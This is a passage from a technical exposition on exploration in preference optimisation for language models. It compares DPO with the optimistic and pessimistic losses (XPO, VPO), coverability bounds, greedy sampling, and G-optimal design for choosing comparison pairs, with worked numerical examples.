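$$\sum_{i=1}^t-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^t\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

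The first sum is the DPO loss. The second rewards the learner for lowering the probability of ordinary responses from the reference policy, which leaves more probability for unusual ones.

This is the SFT term from Liu and colleagues' pessimistic loss with its sign reversed. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, make the symmetry explicit. (The offline half of their method is the pessimistic form of DPO mentioned earlier.) They fit a reward to the labels and add a bonus or a penalty proportional to the best regularized value that reward makes possible. Comparisons leave the reward free to shift, so they require its average under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to be zero. The best possible value is then

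$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the optimal policy for that reward. Favouring rewards with a high value gives the optimistic online loss, and penalizing them gives the pessimistic offline one.

The policies $(0.75c,\;0.25c,\;1-c)$ from Song and colleagues' example show how optimism and pessimism differ. Let the third response have probability $10^{-10}$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $\beta=1$. If the data lack the third response, all these policies have the same DPO loss, and the pessimistic term selects $c=1$. The optimistic term pushes $c$ as low as the policy class permits, so the next policy gives the third response most of the time. Suppose that policy has $c=0.1$, and annotators then prefer the first response to the third. That one comparison adds about 25 to the policy's DPO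 loss, so the next fit selects a different policy. If annotators prefer the third response instead, the learner has found a response that no offline method could have recommended with good reason.

XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with coverability, which is the all-policy $L_\infty$ coverage under the best possible data distribution:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

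With three possible responses, a uniform $\mu$ keeps every ratio at or below 3, so coverability is at most 3 even when $\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$ and all-policy coverage is 100. The best $\mu$ appears only in the proof, so nobody needs to know it. Xie and colleagues show that, when the reward range and the bound on implicit rewards are fixed, XPO reaches a regularized regret of $\varepsilon$ after about $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. In the two-response problem that defeats online DPO, the number of comparisons XPO needs does not grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks.

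This method works partly because it draws one response of each pair from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Xie and colleagues remark that if both came from the current policy, the learner could fail to explore at small $\beta$ even when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has good coverage. If the policy always gives the same response to a prompt, the two responses in each pair are identical and comparing them provides no information.

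XPO has drawbacks, starting with its optimistic term, which makes the loss non-convex even for linear softmax policies. Foster and colleagues note that there is no known way to minimize this loss in polynomial time. They also prove that no label-efficient method can run in polynomial time if it explores only with policies from the linear softmax class, as XPO does. The right $\alpha$ depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is unknown. Coverability can also be very large for a rich policy class, since its only guaranteed upper bound is the number of possible responses. Finally, an optimistic learner collects labels on responses that turn out to be bad, which is acceptable with paid annotators but less so with users.

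The benefit easily disappears in Cen and colleagues' own guarantee. Their bound on cumulative regret over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt T$, but it includes a factor of $e^{2B+B/\beta}$, where $B$ bounds the length of the reward weights. At $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 163,000, while coverage for rewards between 0 and 1 is at most $e^{R/\beta}\approx22{,}000$. In a simulation with ten responses, a suitable amount of optimism slightly raised cumulative regret over the first 100 rounds but lowered it in the long run.

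Later theory suggests that the bonus may not always be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for a learner that samples from the policy optimal for its current estimate, with neither optimism nor pessimism. This is plausible because of the KL penalty. With bounded rewards, every policy that is optimal under the penalty gives each response at least $e^{-R/\beta}$ times the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it, where $R$ is again the reward range, so it can still produce any response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can. At $\beta=0.1$ and $R=1$, however, this factor is only about 1/22,000, which is why plain sampling can still take exponentially long as $\beta$ shrinks. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that in practice online preference optimization is still limited by the responses the learner actually produces.

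### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Kim and colleagues' own paper contains the strongest challenge to the case for on-policy sampling. They construct a sampler before training and mix its pairs with on-policy ones. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels needed does not depend on how well $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers the target.

The construction uses G-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments that chooses which inputs to measure so as to minimize the largest prediction variance. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, ½ and 1. The best design samples only the first and third, each with probability ½. The feature's variance is then 0.25, compared with 0.029 under sampling probabilities of $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$, so each comparison is about 8.5 times as informative.

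Kim and colleagues compute a design of this kind over the responses to each prompt, then a second design that determines how often to use each prompt.

1. Take half the pairs from the design and half from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, label them, and fit DPO. The designed pairs make the estimate accurate in every feature direction, so the resulting policy covers the target well.
2. Take half the pairs from the design and half from the new policy, label them, and fit DPO again. The on-policy pairs now concentrate on the directions that matter under the target policy.

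Each round needs about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features. With $d=10$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 25,000 per round and 50,000 in total. This total is close to the 40,000 for pure on-policy training at $C=10{,}000$, but it does not grow as coverage worsens. The two totals are not exactly comparable, because this theorem measures errors by their effect under the target policy. An earlier exploration method by Xiong and colleagues also avoids dependence on coverage, but it needs a number of rounds proportional to $d$ and must recompute its exploration policy after each one.

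On-policy data are not strictly necessary here. Kim and colleagues prove that the design keeps the variance of every prediction to at most $d^2$ times a common scale. A learner with designed pairs alone would therefore need at most about $d^2$ times as many labels, whatever the coverage of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. So a dataset that developers fix before training can succeed where pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fail. The offline lower bound still stands, because it assumes that the pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The learner's success depends on how informative the comparisons are, and on-policy sampling is one way to make them informative.

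On-policy sampling may still be the most practical method for language models. The design requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, and a separate optimization for each prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a learner can avoid the separate optimizations. Responses with extreme features may also be text that no competent writer would produce, and annotators' preferences between two such texts may not follow the linear rule that the design assumes. On-policy sampling needs no list of features, and it produces responses that the model might give in use. A developer can also combine the two approaches cheaply by sampling many responses from the current model and paying for labels only on pairs that differ in ways the existing labels do not yet cover.
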